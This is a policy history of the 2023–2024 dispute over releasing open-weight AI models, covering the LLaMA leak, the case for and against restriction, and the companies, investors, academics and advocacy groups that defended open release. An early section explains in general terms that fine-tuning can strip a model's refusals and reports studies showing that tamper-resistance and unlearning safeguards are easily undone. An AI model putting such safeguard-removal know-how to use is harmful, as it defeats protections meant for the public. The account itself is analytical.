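# Cross-ideological coalitions defending open AI models, 2023–2024

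## The dispute over open AI models in 2023

In 2023 and 2024 a loose set of companies, researchers and campaigners defended the public release of AI models against proposals to restrict it. This open-model coalition included Meta, venture capital firms, university computer scientists, advocates of AI ethics and digital rights, and libertarian think tanks. It never became one organisation, and its members disagreed about most other questions of technology policy. They may have stood together on this issue because they shared values or evidence, because their interests coincided, or just because they had a common opponent. Judging between these explanations requires understanding the dispute itself, which was about model weights and what people can do once they have a copy.

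### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

A large language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for using them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Meta's LLaMA, the model that set off the dispute, came in four sizes. The largest had 65 billion weights and, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Researchers call a large general-purpose model like this, on which others can build many applications, a foundation model.

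A model with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format. Although training the model takes a data centre, anyone who has the weights can copy them to an external hard drive.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines. Researchers can examine its internals to study why it answers as it does. Users can also fine-tune it by continuing its training on a small set of new examples, for instance to teach it a neglected language or hospital vocabulary. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run filters on their own servers to screen inputs and outputs. But fine-tuning works just as well for removing the refusals, and the filters don't screen a copy running on someone else's computer.

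Researchers have since looked for safeguards that survive tampering, with little success so far. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques meant to resist tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that as few as ten unrelated examples have broken methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

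Release is also permanent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering a model but cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published one of its models over BitTorrent. No single party controls that file-sharing protocol, so nobody, including Mistral, could have withdrawn the model.

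Most of these properties bring both benefits and risks. A bank or clinic that runs a model locally never has to send its records to the developer, but this also means the developer never learns what a fraudster does with the model. Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too, with clever prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can screen the fine-tuning data, block an account or repair the model for everybody at once.

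Confusion over terms complicated the dispute throughout. People outside the company can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if everything else about it stays private. "Open-source AI" is a stricter and contested label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, adopted a definition in October 2024 that also requires public code, information about the training data, and freedom to use the model for any purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) notes that open-weight models can be open source but need not be. In 2023 hardly anyone kept to this distinction. Both Meta and its critics used "open source" to mean that people could download the model.

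### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

Meta's first release was not open in this sense. On 24 February 2023 the company offered LLaMA under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and said it would approve them case by case. Meta said it wanted to share the model because most researchers had no real access to large models, which held back work on bias, toxicity and false statements. But it also wanted to "prevent misuse", so it restricted the licence and vetted applicants.

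The vetting held for about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan and then spread through other AI communities. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta, which would soon become the best-known defender of open weights, did not deny the leak and stood by its release policy. But it also sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown request that described one user's copy as a copyright infringement. That user's page went offline, but the weights kept circulating. Fortune (2023) reported that week that some advocates of open research took the leak calmly and expected it to push developers into building safeguards.

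On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to receive the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention model weights. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta were missing.

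The sentence does not mention open models, but it mattered to the dispute because of who had signed it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their strongest models closed, and their chief executives were now on record that the technology might lead to human extinction. Altman had also said he would support government licences for the makers of the largest models. To people who wanted to download, study or sell open models, this could look like market leaders asking for rules that would keep competitors out.

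The list of names only partly fits that picture. Emad Mostaque signed, and his company, Stability AI, had given away the image generator Stable Diffusion. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed, and nine months later she co-authored Kapoor and colleagues' paper on the benefits and risks of open models. Two senior Microsoft executives signed seven weeks before Microsoft became Meta's preferred partner for an open-weight release. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Roose that the text was so short because it was meant to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies. Signing is therefore weak evidence of a person's views on open weights.

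A week later, on 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and noted that Altman had testified before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier.

The letter is more balanced than that reception suggests. The senators granted that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model in ways that closed systems do not readily allow, and that centralised expertise threatens to entrench the incumbent firms. But they wrote that Meta "should have known" that a model released with so little protection would spread widely. They said the company had published little about testing beyond measurements of bias, and had apparently made no meaningful assessment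 of the risk. They also argued that LLaMA, once out, would always be available to criminals, whereas the owner of a centralised model can adapt it when abuse appears.

Their evidence was weaker than their argument. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. But ChatGPT was a finished consumer product and LLaMA was a raw foundation model that Meta had offered for research, so the comparison shows mostly that one company had added refusals and the other had not yet tried to. They also wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. They listed fraud, spam, malware, harassment and sexual images as harms, but did not mention extinction. People who wanted limits on open release had differing fears,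 just as its defenders had differing goals.

The letter ended with nine questions. One was whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model should not be public, for instance because it was too large or too capable at particular tasks. Lawmakers considered versions of that question for much of the next year.

On 18 July, Meta and Microsoft released Llama 2 on more open terms than the first LLaMA. It was free for research and commercial use, with weights for both the raw model and a version tuned for conversation. Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, and said that openness was "safer" because thousands of outside developers could stress-test the models and find problems fast. This time the company described its safety testing, which included attacks by hired outsiders, and added a guide to responsible use and a policy prohibiting certain uses. Those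 prohibitions are enough to exclude Llama 2 from the later definition of open source, whatever Meta called it. The release addressed much of the senators' complaint about documentation, but not the problem that released weights cannot be recalled. When outsiders find a flaw, Meta can fix it in the next version, but the fix does not reach copies whose users choose not to update.

### The case for restriction and the case for release

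*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was the fullest statement of the case for restriction that year. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had served software and most AI development well, and that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. Their argument concerned future models, which they expected might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

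Seger and colleagues argue that the benefits of open-source software do not carry over to highly capable foundation models. When programmers publish code, outsiders find the bugs, and openness has on the whole helped defenders more than attackers. Flaws in a foundation model take time and money to study, and the fixes are often neither simple nor reliable. No one can make users install those fixes, and malicious users have reason not to. Attackers who have the weights can also remove the safeguards or train the model in new dangerous abilities without oversight. If serious harm follows, the developer cannot undo the release. Seger and colleagues would rather release models in stages and give vetted researchers and auditors deeper access. They conclude that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially".

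On the other side, Kapoor and colleagues first argue that public weights let outside researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model themselves instead of relying on what its maker chooses to show. They also argue that research needs the weights because companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. The companies' filters also block outputs that some studies require, such as simulations of human behaviour that must include abusive people. A later paper, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), describes the difficulty more precisely. There may be one model or several behind a chat window, with unknown processing before and after, so a scientist who measures the output cannot tell what produced it.

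Open weights also encourage competition, because many firms can build on them, which reduces a few developers' control of downstream markets. Those firms can decide for themselves what model behaviour is acceptable, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for everybody. Kapoor and colleagues were not disinterested, since they included staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, though writing for themselves. But they attach caveats to these benefits. Nobody can tell for certain from the weights what data a model was trained on, and developers of open models generally see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

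The two papers disagree less than the public dispute suggests. Peter Cihon of GitHub and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, commented on the paper by Seger and colleagues and co-wrote the one by Kapoor and colleagues. Both groups accept that release is irreversible and that anyone who has a released model can remove its safeguards. They differ on what to do while evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues ask what anyone could do if a dangerous model had already been released. Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing technology such as web search already make possible, and they found that most past studies had not measured it.

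NTIA (2024) requested public comments on the question in February 2024 and received 332. It adopted the marginal-risk approach and concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It also warned that proof of a danger might arrive only after a model with that danger was already public. Both papers could be right, because weak evidence of added harm from Llama 2 is little help in predicting the risks of models several generations later, and concern about those later models would have been a poor reason to withhold Llama 2. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still presents both concerns, that opening some models could enable acute misuse and that closing others could concentrate power and hamper science.

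### Timeline, March 2023 to October 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2023 | The weights of Meta's LLaMA leak on 4chan |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence extinction statement |
| 6 June 2023 | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley write to Meta about the leak |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2, free for commercial use |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI that calls for a report on open weights |
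| 31 October 2023 | Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, publishes a joint statement in defence of openness |
| 5 December 2023 | Meta and IBM launch the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI |
| 8–9 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, which partly exempts open models |
| 26 February 2024 | NTIA opens its consultation on open weights |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA recommends monitoring open models and no restrictions for the time being |
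| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models |
| 28 October 2024 | The Open Source Initiative publishes its definition of open-source AI |

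## The groups that defended open models and what each stood to gain

The members of the open-model coalition wanted different things from open weights. Most gave their reasons at the time in essays, Senate testimony and comments to NTIA, where they usually also discussed AI risk and regulation. Because groups wrote these documents to persuade, the documents are better evidence of what a group was willing to endorse publicly than of its motives. Knowing where a group's money came from helps in judging those motives.

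### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's commercial reasoning in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He reasoned from the fact that Meta doesn't sell access to models. It earns almost all its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, so offering Llama as a free download takes no customers away from it. OpenAI does sell access to its models, so it would be giving away its main product if it released its best one.

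Releasing its models costs Meta little, and Zuckerberg argued that it would help Meta avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way it depended on Apple. Many people use Meta's apps on Apple's phones, and he complained that Apple's fees and rules had stopped Meta from building products it wanted to build.

Meta could have avoided that dependence by training Llama and keeping it private. But Zuckerberg thought a private model would fall behind, as the closed versions of the Unix operating system fell behind Linux, which anyone could use and improve. If thousands of outside developers use Llama, chip makers have a reason to tune their hardware for it and programmers find cheaper ways to run it, which benefits Meta too. For example, if Meta spent $10 billion a year on running models and outsiders found a way to cut that cost by a tenth, it would save $1 billion a year. Zuckerberg said Meta had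 already saved billions by publishing the designs of its data-centre equipment, which suppliers then standardised on. He also expected competitors to have models about as good as Llama at any given time, so giving it away would not sacrifice much of a lead.

AI models are what economists call a complement to Meta's business, something people use alongside its product. Meta gains when models get cheaper because cheap models help advertisers make more adverts and users make more posts. A good free model also limits what OpenAI and Google can charge for theirs, though Zuckerberg said little about this benefit.

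By this reasoning, Meta would have much less incentive to release the weights if it built a model far ahead of its rivals or began to charge for access. Zuckerberg's frankness about self-interest was also part of his pitch to developers, who want to know that there will be a next version of Llama before they build on it, and find a profit motive more reassuring than a principle. The profit motive turned out to be less dependable than it looked. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had become more cautious about open release by July 2025, and *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he returned to it in August 2026.

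He also appealed to values. Fortune quotes him calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads the benefits of AI and keeps a few companies from concentrating power. On risk, he argued that governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, could use open models to stop attackers who have less. That seems reasonable for fraud or spam, where defenders can run a model over every message, but much less so for a biological weapon, because defenders may detect an attack without being able to stop it. Yann LeCun was blunter, saying in an online argument that people were lobbying governments to limit open-source AI and that some of them invoked "the fantasy of existential risk" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

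### Venture investors

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) managed $42 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm describes itself as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025).

Some of that interest is direct, since a16z led a funding round for Mistral in December 2023. But it probably has more at stake in companies that build on other people's models. a16z said in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that it had met thousands of start-ups building applications on open language models, and complained that a new federal AI safety board had no seat for them. A start-up that rents a closed model pays for every request, and its supplier can raise the price, retire the model or launch a competing product.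 With open weights, the start-up can run the model itself or choose between hosting companies, so it keeps more of its revenue, which benefits its investors.

The firm's founders turned this into a general political programme in July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called start-ups "Little Tech" and described bad government policy as the greatest threat to them. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, whatever their party. They argued that large companies begin as start-ups but later seek regulatory capture, in the form of rules that new firms cannot afford to follow.

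AI takes up only part of the agenda, which doesn't mention open models. Andreessen and Horowitz also complained about the treatment of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop certain start-ups, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains that they said would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital. Karpf (2024) reports in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that their firm, a16z, put nearly $50 million into political action committees between December 2023 and July 2024, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's main committee. Karpf is openly critical of the agenda, but the spending suggests that open models were a fairly small part of what a16z wanted from politics.

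Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued that governments should punish the misuse of AI and not regulate how models are developed. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, the firm listed laws that officials could already enforce against misuse, including consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust law. It argued that compliance rules hurt start-ups most because some have no lawyer on staff. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, made the same point about California's SB 1047 in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, calling the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation".

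Y Combinator, which funds start-ups at their earliest stage, had a similar interest. About half of its companies worked on AI by June 2024, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). Its president, Garry Tan, also borrowed the phrase "little tech". *Why YC went to DC* (Tan, 2024) describes a trip to Washington to speak to politicians of both parties about open-source AI and other subjects. The two firms wanted the same thing for open models but disagreed about how government had treated large companies. Tan complained that Big Tech had faced too little oversight for most of the century, with disastrous results for competition and for users of social media. Andreessen, who sat on Meta's board, blamed government and thought large companies had faced too much of it.

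### The OpenAI stake

a16z's investment in OpenAI complicates the idea that the firm was just defending its investments. In early 2023, it was among several firms that agreed to buy OpenAI shares in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion. Y Combinator also owned a stake, according to Transformer. Limits on open weights would have removed some of OpenAI's competition, so both investors were opposing a policy that might have made one of their holdings more valuable.

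The firm could still be acting out of self-interest. A venture fund owns pieces of many companies, and a modest gain for hundreds of start-ups could easily outweigh a loss on one, particularly if the fund bought that one late and at a high price. A fund that owns both kinds of company also profits whether open or closed models win. But nobody can infer the firm's position from a list of its holdings.

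Vinod Khosla's case also shows how hard it is to predict investors' positions on open models from their financial interests. His firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, and Andreessen was also an investor in the company, but in March 2024 the two argued in public about whether advanced AI should be open. Confino reports that Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source, while Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. OpenAI may well have mattered more to Khosla's returns than to Andreessen's, which could explain the disagreement, but this kind of explanation can be made to fit either position after the fact.

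In March 2026 OpenAI said that a16z would co-lead part of a funding round totalling more than $120 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). If a16z's stake in OpenAI determined its politics, its support for open models should have weakened. Four months later, however, Horowitz was still making the case for them and discussing what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate, according to the podcast summary in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). The remaining explanations are that open models benefit a16z's portfolio as a whole and that the firm sincerely believes in them. These are hard to separate because either would lead a16z to support the same policy.

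### Academics

University researchers needed model weights released by others because few of them could afford to train a large model. The economists who signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, including Susan Athey of Stanford and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon, expected open-source AI to greatly help the world economy at very low cost. They accepted that national security agencies might need to limit malicious use, but asked the agencies to do so with as little damage to open development as possible.

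Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has long taught machine learning at Stanford, also runs AI Fund, which builds and finances start-ups, so he had an investor's interest as well as a researcher's. His statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts, was titled *AI is a General Purpose Technology* and compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender or a weapon, and it makes sense to regulate the weapon, but nobody would regulate motors by horsepower. Ng thought President Biden's executive order made the equivalent mistake by treating the amount of computation used in training as a sign of danger.

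Ng supported some regulation. He wanted rules for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, more money for government agencies to study AI risks, and stricter transparency requirements for services with many users. Meta, with its billions of users, would have been among the first companies subject to those requirements.

He wrote "I just don't get it" about human extinction. To show how he would estimate the risk over a century, he broke one scenario into three steps. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice or stop it at under 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1 in 100. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million.

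Ng called these figures hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. Multiplying the figures works only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. An AI system able to plan humanity's extinction would presumably also be good at hiding the plan and getting weapons. If both later steps had a chance of 1 in 2, the result would be 1 in 4,000, so it depends almost entirely on numbers that Ng chose by intuition. Other academics who defended open models disagreed with him about the danger. Dawn Song, for example, had signed the extinction statement.

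### AI-ethics and digital-rights advocates

Researchers in AI ethics study how automated systems harm people, for example when facial recognition makes more mistakes on darker skin. Like other academics, they need access to the systems they examine. Digital-rights groups defend privacy and free expression online, and most had no product that depended on open models. Mozilla was an exception because the non-profit foundation owns a software company and, in 2023, was also investing in its own AI laboratory.

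Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, testified at the same Senate forum series as Ng, and both men had signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, but they wanted nearly opposite things on regulation. In *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) told senators that regulation was necessary and that they should be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate AI only at the application level.

He gave the example of a company that adapts a leading AI laboratory's model into a mental-health chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. Ng's approach would put the duties on the company that offers the chatbot. Surman answered that bias and false statements often enter during the original training, where the laboratory is in a much better position than a customer to correct them. He argued that each should be liable for what it could have prevented.

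He wanted binding rules for open-source developers too, but proportionate ones. He said that a large technology company releasing models as part of its business strategy could bear more than a small non-profit, and he did not want the fear of lawsuits to paralyse small public-interest projects. He opposed restrictive licences for AI because they would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers. He also warned that many actors used talk of openness "as a facade" for their own interests. He did not name Meta, but no other company fitted the description so well in November 2023. He and LeCun had both signed the joint statement eight days earlier.

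Surman also asked for a federal privacy law and strong rules on commercial surveillance, partly because he expected social media companies to collect even more personal data to train AI. Meta depends on targeted advertising, so these proposals would have affected the business that paid for Llama.

Other groups of this kind sent comments to NTIA in March 2024. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the government to use "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) wanted policy to encourage a strong open-source AI ecosystem and warned against restrictions based on vaguely defined security risks. These groups asked for restraint on one question, whether people may publish weights, but most of their other requests to lawmakers were for more rules.

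### Free-market think tanks

Free-market and libertarian think tanks started from a general dislike of regulating technology before it has hurt anyone. They sold no models and had no obvious product at stake, though any think tank's independence depends on who funds it. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute mentions a small interest as a user, since open models have advantages for non-profits like itself.

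The Institute told NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing models. American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, but model weights are a harder case because programmers write code partly for other people to read, and nobody reads billions of weights. The Institute also thought that punishing concrete misuse would work better than regulating models in advance. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise asked NTIA to base regulation on actual rather than speculative harms (ICLE 2024).

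Punishment after the fact works well when a court can find the culprit and order compensation, but not when the harm is too large for anyone to repay, or when the offender ran an open model at home and left no record with its developer. Seger and colleagues worried about these latter situations, so the think tanks and the advocates of restriction were partly thinking of different dangers.

R Street, a think tank in Washington, saw a potential contradiction in NTIA's inquiries. The agency had spent the previous year asking how to make AI systems more transparent, and now it was asking whether some were too open. But it is consistent to want auditors to examine a model and not want criminals to have a copy, and Seger and colleagues had proposed deeper access for vetted auditors for this reason. R Street's point is stronger as a practical warning, because someone must decide which auditors to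 admit, and that might be the company under examination.

### Open-source organisations and start-ups

Some members of the coalition built their business on open models. Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing models and sells computing and other services to its users, so it benefits when developers publish more. Mistral released open weights to become known quickly, while selling access to other models that it kept private. The non-profit EleutherAI worked mainly on open models. The Open Source Initiative wanted to protect its authority over the term "open source", which gave it a reason both to defend open AI and to argue with Meta about what counted as open.

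Staff of all four signed Mozilla's statement, which acknowledges that open models carry risks but says proprietary ones do too. EleutherAI went further in its comment to NTIA, calling restrictions on open weights a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in its comment that open models could help places that had historically had less access to knowledge.

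A ban on publishing large models would have threatened Hugging Face and EleutherAI more directly than it threatened Meta, which could have kept using Llama inside its own apps. But both organizations were committed to openness before the dispute began. EleutherAI had published language models since 2021, when no such ban was in prospect.

### A manifesto against "tech ethics"

These groups were furthest apart in October 2023. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) described a six-decade campaign of "mass demoralization" against technology, under names including "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "social responsibility" and "existential risk". He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He also attacked credentialed experts who, in his view, played God with other people's lives.

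Fifteen days later Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, signed Mozilla's statement. Four people who worked more or less in tech ethics also signed it: Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League after her research on facial recognition; Abeba Birhane, who had documented abusive material in training data; and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies.

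Midha's signature alone is limited evidence, since he did not write the manifesto and may not have agreed with all of it. Andreessen said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that his firm had a written code of ethics and that Meta, where he was a director, employed many people in trust and safety. The signers also acknowledged having different and sometimes divergent perspectives. Even so, it is hard to argue that a shared philosophy of technology brought them together.

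Andreessen's list oddly put "existential risk" next to "tech ethics". In 2023 people who worked on these subjects often disagreed, and many ethics researchers complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Andreessen treated both as parts of one campaign, although he and many of the ethicists both opposed the people warning of extinction. He also named "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" as enemies, and on this point he sounded like the American left.

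### The anti-monopoly letter

On 4 December 2023, eleven advocacy groups, including the Open Markets Institute, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge, wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the White House's National Economic Council (Tech Oversight, 2023). They praised Biden's executive order but thought it did too little to stop large technology companies from dominating AI.

The eleven groups had a similar worry to Andreessen's, but they disagreed with him about where monopolies come from. Andreessen held that free markets prevent monopolies and that companies stay dominant by getting the government to protect them. The groups thought the market would produce dominance by itself. AI infrastructure costs so much that the largest companies start with an advantage, and they can add to it by buying start-ups or taking stakes in them, as Microsoft had done with OpenAI and Google and Amazon with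 Anthropic. The letter cites a count of 73 AI start-ups that five companies, including Meta, had bought by May 2023.

The groups therefore wanted a larger role for government, including public investment in infrastructure. They asked the White House to consider separating parts of the large companies, requiring them to treat customers equally, and creating public alternatives. They mentioned open-source software once, in the same list, and said nothing about model weights. The letter is good evidence of how concern about concentrated power could lead the left to support open source, but it shows only mild support for open models in particular. Public Knowledge addressed open models more directly in March 2024, when it asked NTIA to weigh their marginal risks against their distinctive benefits (Public Knowledge, 2024).

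Acquisitions divided the two camps most sharply. Andreessen and Horowitz complained in their agenda that regulators were blocking large companies from buying start-ups. Investors often get their money back through such sales, but the anti-monopoly groups saw them as a way for large companies to get rid of future rivals. Both camps could favour open models as a check on the biggest firms and still disagree about whether those firms should be allowed to buy the start-ups that used them.

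### The groups compared

| Group | Material interest | Stated value | View of AI risk | View of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cheaper technology and no dependence on a rival's model | Wide access, and power that a few companies do not control | Openness improves safety; LeCun dismisses existential risk | Opposes limits on open release |
| Venture investors (a16z, Y Combinator) | Start-ups that need not rent models from large firms; also stakes in OpenAI | Competition, growth and technological progress | Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic | a16z wants to punish misuse and leave model development alone; Tan wants more scrutiny of Big Tech |
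| Academics | Models they can study and could not afford to train | Independent research | Divided: Ng sees no plausible path to extinction, while Song signed the extinction statement | Ng wants rules for applications and not for models |
| AI-ethics and digital-rights advocates | Access for audits; Mozilla also has products | Accountability, privacy and rights | Mainly present harms such as bias and loss of privacy | Surman wants binding rules for models and applications, in proportion to the developer's size |
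| Anti-monopoly groups | No evident commercial stake | An economy that large companies do not control | Mainly concentrated economic power | Strong antitrust action and public alternatives |
| Free-market think tanks | Small, apart from donors' interests | Free speech and open markets | Concrete harms matter more than speculative ones | Punish harm after it happens |
| Open-source organisations and start-ups | Their products, research or standing depend on openness | Shared knowledge and wide participation | Open and closed models both carry risks | EleutherAI expects restrictions on weights to cost more than they achieve |

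## How the joint statements and the AI Alliance were built

People who disagreed this much could still sign the same text if it was carefully worded. Defenders of open models circulated three joint texts in the second half of 2023. Meta collected signatures for a statement of support around the release of Llama 2 in July. Mozilla published its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness on 31 October, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent a letter to President Biden three days later. In December, Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance, which recruited institutions instead of individuals.

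### Three texts for three audiences

The statement Meta put on its website has three sentences and 41 words. Its signers support "an open innovation approach to AI", say this approach brings visibility, scrutiny and trust, and expect everyone to benefit from the opening of "today's Llama models". Meta named no author and presumably wrote the text itself. The statement is not addressed to anyone and contains no request. It worked much like a product endorsement from 99 people, listed with their job titles.

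The text is short enough to leave out nearly everything in dispute, including misuse, regulation and the restrictions in Llama's licence. The signers wrote "open innovation" where Meta usually said "open source", which avoided an argument about definitions. They endorsed only "today's" models, a limit that Meta repeated in the title, so people who worried mainly about future models, as Seger and colleagues did, could have signed without contradicting themselves.

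The letter to Biden targeted the executive order on AI that he had signed four days earlier. According to the Press Herald, a16z sent the letter, and the signers included Amjad Masad of the programming company Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI*, describes the group as academics, venture capital executives and heads of AI start-ups, and reports that they offered to talk with the administration about rules that would leave room for open-source AI.

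McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed the letter, gives a fuller but partisan account of its argument in *Open Source AI*. He says the signers argued that open models are more secure because outsiders can find their flaws, that closed models often lack oversight, and that earlier open-source projects had spread innovation without sacrificing security. His summary does not mention discrimination or workers, which the order also covered. McNamara praised open source as technology "free from the heavy hand of large capital interests", although the letter came from a venture capital firm. The letter also contained a false claim that researchers had solved the problem of understanding how AI models reach their answers.

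Its main complaint was about the order's term "dual-use foundation model", which, as Le explains it, the critics found so broad and vague that it would impose reporting duties on small companies. The order applied the term to models with at least tens of billions of weights that do well, or that someone could easily modify to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The largest LLaMA model was big enough to meet the size requirement. But for most models, the duty to report started, for the time being, at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so LLaMA's 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens come to about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1/180 of the threshold, so a start-up that adapted LLaMA had nothing to report. The complaint makes more sense as a prediction that officials would later lower the threshold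 or attach heavier duties to the same definition.

Mozilla wrote for the widest audience. It published its statement the day after Biden signed the order and the day before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety. The signers addressed no government by name and wrote about "AI governance" in general. They asked for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", which they hoped would support independent research, help regulators monitor large AI systems and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They did not propose any rules, whether a size threshold, a licence, a liability standard or an exemption for open models. Mozilla didn't credit an author either. The first two signers listed are Camille François of Columbia University and Mozilla's president, Mark Surman.

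### Room for disagreement in Mozilla's statement

The statement published by Mozilla is about 360 words long, and its opening resembles the other side's extinction statement. In May, the signers of the extinction statement had called for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority" alongside other "societal-scale risks". The signers of Mozilla's statement said that embracing openness, transparency and broad access should be a global priority, and later referred to "society-scale harm". The similarity seems deliberate, since they shared the goal of preventing very large harms but disagreed about how to reach it.

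Throughout the text, the signers treat openness as a means to safety. They wrote that if the objectives are safety, security and accountability, then openness and transparency are "essential ingredients". People who valued openness for its own sake could accept this as a further reason for it, and people who cared only about safety could agree too. But by the same reasoning, if releasing some future model would make people less safe, that would count against releasing it. Someone who believes in a right to publish weights would not accept that conclusion, but could sign without having to say so.

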